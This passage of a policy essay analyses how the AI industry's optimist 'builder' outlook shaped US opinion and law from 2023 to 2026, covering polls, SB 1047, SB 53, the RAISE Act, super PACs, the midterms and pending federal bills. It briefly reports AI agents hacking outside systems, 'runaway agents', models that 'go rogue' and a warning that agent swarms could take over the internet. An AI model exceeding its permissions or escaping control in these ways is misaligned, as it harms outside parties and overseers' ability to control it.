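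There is clearer evidence that his post changed what people talked about than that it changed what they thought. In late September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already reported in March that people were using AI more while liking it less. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February survey and 64% in AP-NORC's September survey, although the two offered slightly different answer choices. By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry two weeks after the post. Support for more regulation rose by six points in Navigator's polls between December 2025 and October 2026, but that period also includes the fight over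 data centers and OpenAI's runaway agents.

### Did the optimists make a difference?

After three years of optimistic essays and podcasts, very few Americans think AI is moving too slowly. The simplest explanation is that the optimists failed to persuade the public, but concern might have risen further without them. Attitudes toward AI improved in Gallup's polls between 2023 and 2025. Persuasion could explain this, but so could people getting used to chatbots that helped them and harmed nobody they knew. Most Americans may also never have heard the optimists' argument, since an episode of the a16z podcast reaches so few of them directly.

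Experiments can separate the effect of a message from the effects of other events. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three in 2025 with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. So warnings can shift opinion, at least right after people read them, without necessarily distracting them from other problems. However, reading a headline is much less exposure than listening to podcasts for a year, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether calling someone a doomer makes her less convincing.

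There is better evidence that the optimists mainly influenced elites. In describing its media strategy, a16z approvingly quotes a writer who says that in "insider media" the public is "never the audience being catered to". The firm adds only that it wants to let many more people become insiders. Andreessen already had access to power when he published the manifesto, and he was due to speak at a Senate forum on AI eight days later. Sun's remark about the force of the word "doomer" in Washington also supports this view. But many founders disliked regulation long before 2023, so the essays may have given them better words for what they already believed. Elites can also change their minds when voters do. Sun visited Washington in February and March 2026 and found that between the two trips policymakers had gone from dismissing AI to scrambling for ideas because their constituents were worried.

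Republican voters may have moved a little toward the builders. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in AI companies fell from 60% to 53%, while among Democrats it rose from 59% to 65%. Republicans also became more confident that the government could regulate AI effectively, while Democrats became much less confident. The most likely cause is that Trump took office and several builders joined him, since voters often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from their party's leaders. The gain looks fragile, because in Gallup's polls the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in the latest year.

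Some critics believe the optimists helped cause the backlash by sounding arrogant. Startups that advertise the replacement of all human labor are unlikely to have reassured workers, and three quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. But the timing doesn't fit well, because concern jumped before the manifesto, and people would object to higher electricity bills whatever investors said. The distrusted leaders also include Amodei and Altman, who have frightened people as well as promising them great benefits. The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei's warnings for the industry's unpopularity. Polls can't show whether he or the optimists' critics are right, because the public heard the boasts and the warnings together.

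A fairly cheap experiment could test the effect of tone. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either the manifesto's case for economic growth or the same case plus the manifesto's list of enemies, then ask both groups how strictly the government should regulate AI. If the second group wanted stricter rules than the first, that would show the optimists' tone was working against them.

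## Has the outlook changed AI law?

The builders' outlook has helped to weaken AI laws but has seldom blocked them for long. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's strictest bill in 2024, then signed a much milder one a year later. Investors who shared the outlook got jobs in the White House and changed how officials talked about AI, but the Senate refused to suspend state AI laws. A super PAC funded by the builders lost its biggest races in the 2026 general election. Large companies lobbied for most of the same things, so the builders' influence usually can't be separated from the industry's.

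The outlook could change AI law by blocking bills, by reducing the duties or fines that laws impose, or by changing how officials talk about regulation. The last effect is harder to measure, but it can still matter because officials who have learned to call safety rules "barriers" are likely to remove them.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins in August 2024, although most of the big AI companies and many startups opposed it. Investors called the bill a threat to invention. It originally allowed jail only for people who lied to the state in sworn statements, but Y Combinator warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their work. The opposition weakened the bill before it reached Governor Newsom. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, removed the criminal penalty anyway, along with a planned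 agency for frontier models and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill could create "a false sense of security" because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is an argument for a broader law. But he also made the builders' argument that the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public.

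Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill. His message noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and the state depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry. Nancy Pelosi, the most powerful Democrat in San Francisco, had called the bill "ill informed". Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, so he did not oppose regulation in general. Legislators had heard the same arguments from founders and still passed the bill, so the opposition succeeded by persuading one person, Newsom, who was also hearing from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

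### Why investors turned to Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024. Their reasons included AI, cryptocurrency and President Biden's proposed tax on the very rich. The Republican platform that month promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government.

Andreessen later said that a meeting with Biden's officials that May had helped settle the matter. He told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that the officials expected two or three large companies to dominate AI under close government control and had advised him not to fund AI startups. He said that when he objected that the government could not restrict mathematics, they answered that it had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War.

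No record of the meeting is public, and Biden's published policies do not match this account. His executive order did not require anyone to get a license. In July 2024 his Commerce Department advised against restricting models that anyone can download, which are the ones startups rely on most. The officials may have been making a prediction that Andreessen took for a plan. Still, he had some reason to worry, because in 2023 the White House had negotiated its first safety commitments with seven companies, most of them very large.

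Even if Andreessen remembers the meeting accurately, it can't show that AI was the deciding factor in his endorsement. His firm had been angry about cryptocurrency rules for much longer. Other investors who changed sides had their own reasons, and most of those investors were not at the meeting.

The alliance had its clearest effect on appointments, which let people who already held the outlook write policy. Trump chose David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior adviser on AI. Michael Kratsios, Peter Thiel's former chief of staff, took charge of science policy.

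### What Sacks did in office

Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Sacks can take little credit for this, because the Republican Party had promised it months before Trump chose him. Three days later, Trump ordered his advisers, including Sacks, to write a national plan for AI.

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its introduction used the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!", and the plan called for faster permits for data centers and power lines. It also directed federal agencies to steer AI funding away from states whose AI rules they considered burdensome. But the plan treated some safety concerns as legitimate, and called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks.

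The language changed more than the policy did. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, Vice President JD Vance, who once worked for Thiel, said the AI future would be "won by building" and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says the "headlining message" of Trump's administration is that regulation is a barrier to innovation. It contrasts this with 2023, when AI companies insisted they were worried about safety and wanted regulation.

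Sacks also helped loosen export controls on AI chips. The administration scrapped Biden's limits on sales to most of the world, approved large deals with Gulf states and let Nvidia sell some of its chips to China. The sales to China are in tension with the builders' warning that China must not win. Sacks replied that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and build an industry that did not need American technology.

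Nvidia's lobbying explains the same decisions at least as well. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that the company spent $1.9 million on lobbying in one quarter of 2025, up from $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had direct access to Trump. Sacks and Nvidia wanted the same result, and nobody outside the White House can tell which had more influence.

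### The Senate's 99-to-1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that no startup could follow 50 different sets of rules, and that the confusion would help China. Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups for the largest technology companies backed the idea. This was the builders' most ambitious attempt to block AI laws, because it would have applied to future laws as well as existing ones.

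Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, tied the ban to federal broadband funding so that it would qualify for a budget bill. The objections that mattered came from fellow Republicans. Seventeen governors defended states' right to make their own laws. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children from harmful products and musicians from software that copies their voices. Cruz offered her a five-year ban with exceptions, and she accepted.

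After hearing of the moratorium deal, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the newsletter Transformer, wrote that the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight". In *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Transformer recalls with some embarrassment that Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. The Senate had 53 Republicans, so four of them could remove the ban if every Democrat agreed. Once Blackburn stopped supporting it, its remaining supporters expected to lose and had no reason to vote for an unpopular measure. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote was a defeat for the builders, but it is weak evidence of fear of AI catastrophe, because most of the senators' public arguments were about children, artists and states' rights.

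### Milder laws in two states

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and whose startup had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener drew on the group's report for SB 53, his milder disclosure bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

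New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, that June. One of its two sponsors was Alex Bores, a State Assembly member and former engineer. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace much of the text with California's. A Transformer headline on December 12 read "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". Hochul signed the act the following week, after legislators agreed to a compromise.

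| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it mainly covers | Models costing over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Models costing over $100 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
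| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

The most important loss is the ban on releasing dangerous models. If a company finds that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, SB 53 requires it to publish how it handles such risks but does not prohibit it from releasing the model. The fines are also small for such large companies, since a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue.

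Opponents of AI regulation clearly weakened these laws, but only some of them were founders. Large companies and their trade groups made similar demands, and some people who wanted strong rules thought disclosure was a sensible first step. Hochul could also argue that matching California's law would make both easier to follow. This partly addressed the builders' complaint about conflicting state rules, since the two main state laws on frontier AI now have similar requirements.

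The industry soon cited California's SB 53 as a reason for Congress to act. Transformer reported in October 2025 that a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, said the law meant Congress should now "advance a unified, national framework".

### An order against state laws

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption (the overriding of state laws by federal law) as part of a defense bill. They failed, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that Sacks had helped to write. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

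Trump argued that companies needed one rulebook to beat China. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, was among those who objected that the order would protect technology companies at the expense of children and the states. Sacks answered that the administration would not challenge child safety laws.

Only Congress or the courts can overturn a state law, so the president's order left SB 53 in force and did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act days later. The order may still have discouraged some state AI bills, but that effect is hard to measure because nobody can count bills that were never introduced. For example, a legislator in a poor rural state might drop an AI bill to protect $50 million in broadband funding.

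Of these decisions, the outlook's influence is clearest in the order, because an investor who openly shared that outlook helped write the text. But the largest companies also wanted preemption, and Trump has often used federal money to pressure states over matters unrelated to technology.

### The builders' super PAC

A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The builders' main super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, weeks after the moratorium failed. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had about $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026)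 names another donor, Joe Lonsdale, who gave the builder class its name.

In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) writes that the group aims to block state rules and punish the legislators who promote them. The group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had frightened Congress in 2024. If a group like this spends $10 million to beat one sponsor of an AI bill, a hundred other legislators may decide that sponsoring the next one is too risky. It also needs a reputation for winning, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how Fairshake maintains one. Fairshake's spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. But in 74 of these its candidate was already the favorite, and it won only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million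 went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future made an example of Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, by spending more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which works for the immigration authorities, although Lonsdale, one of the group's backers, co-founded the company. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its immigration work.

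A rival network called Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him. Much of its money also comes from the AI industry. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit in the network, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), on the condition that none of it pays for elections. Sledge, whose total for the race is slightly lower than Stan's, found that the race accounted for 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

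Bores, who wrote an AI law and whom Leading the Future had campaigned against, came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not gain an opponent of regulation. The result does not show that Leading the Future's attack worked, because Bores had more outside money behind him than against him, and voters in a crowded primary had many other things to think about.

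The fight seems to have made the industry more careful. Just before the general election, Sledge calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats its candidates were sure to win, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

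In 2026, groups that favored stronger AI rules outspent groups on the builders' side, although people worried about AI are often described as outspent by the industry. By Gage's count, the groups favoring stronger rules spent $44.4 million for or against candidates, and the builders' side spent $27.9 million. White's tracker puts the total at $79 million. The pro-regulation side includes populists who care less about catastrophe than about who controls AI, and some of them get money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

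### Money or a Democratic wave?

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The groups that favored stronger AI rules did much better than Leading the Future, as Gage's record of the main contests shows.

| Group | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed three Republicans in competitive races | All lost |
| Public First | Backed four Democrats | All won |
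| Public First | Backed five Republicans | Four lost, one won |
| Tomorrow Together (populist) | Opposed six Republicans | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance (populist) | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All lost |

Party explains nearly all of this. The two industry-funded networks backed eight Republicans in these races, and seven of them lost, whichever network had paid for the ads. In one Florida House race, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported his Republican opponent. Moskowitz won, so the builders' network beat the safety movement's, but Democrats were winning almost everywhere. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave "are hard to separate".

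The builders' most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, made that support into a slogan, calling her "Data Center Darline," and won.

The veto of SB 1047 did not harm the career of Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill and SB 53. Public First backed him, and he won the San Francisco seat that Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047, is leaving.

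Writers disagree about how much AI contributed to the wave. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victory partly to anxiety about AI, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes it partly to anger over data centers. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim could still be right, because a lifelong Democrat who worries about AI would probably have voted for a Democrat anyway.

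The ballot measures are clearer evidence because people voted directly on data centers, and they went against them in 40 of 41 local measures. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026), a critic of the industry, also cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races had run ads against technology companies or data centers. But people often vote against data centers because of noise, water or electricity bills, and they may have no opinion about whether AI could escape human control.

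### Washington changes its mind

The administration had begun to act on AI before the election. In the summer of 2026 AI agents hacked outside systems, and in September Jacob Coxon and others left AI companies and issued public warnings. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The same week Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that handles most AI bills, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

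*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It adds that a new bill requiring approval before a model's release would "in effect" formalize what the administration was already doing. Less than two years earlier, Vance had mocked hand-wringing about safety. The builders had gained their influence through executive orders and appointments, which a president can reverse without Congress.

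Preemption of state laws also lost support. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Two days later, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The signers included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The bill Anthropic was circulating in October would also have overridden some state laws, and Hashim feared that it would prevent stronger regulation later.

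None of the three serious bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
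| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, and liability for harm to outsiders |
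| Lets the regulator limit the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

MONITOR's approval requirement is stricter than anything in SB 1047, which would have let developers release a model without the state's permission. SAFE goes further by letting CAISI, whose name included the word "safety" until 2025, limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require people to oversee their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Such a power contradicts the builders' most basic belief about AI, that the people who make it should decide how fast it advances.

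These are still only proposals. On the morning after the election, Hashim estimated that the Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would be four short. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each house, and the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, because he hates losing and AI companies have begun to soften their opposition.

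Democrats could also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that the Democrats who won are a varied group and agree on little about AI. They also report that executives at Sacks's venture firm help direct a political group, Innovation Council Action, so his circle can still influence the debate now that he has left his White House post. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028.

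Politicians in both parties now speak differently about AI. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards people voted for. Spicer (2026), Trump's first press secretary, urges Republicans to write Trump's agreement on AI into law in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*. In 2025, few people close to Trump were asking for AI safety laws. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, still uses some of the old language, saying he wants safeguards that let America move fast.

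The builders may now gain more from delay than from opposition. SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Amodei has warned that a capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet well before then.
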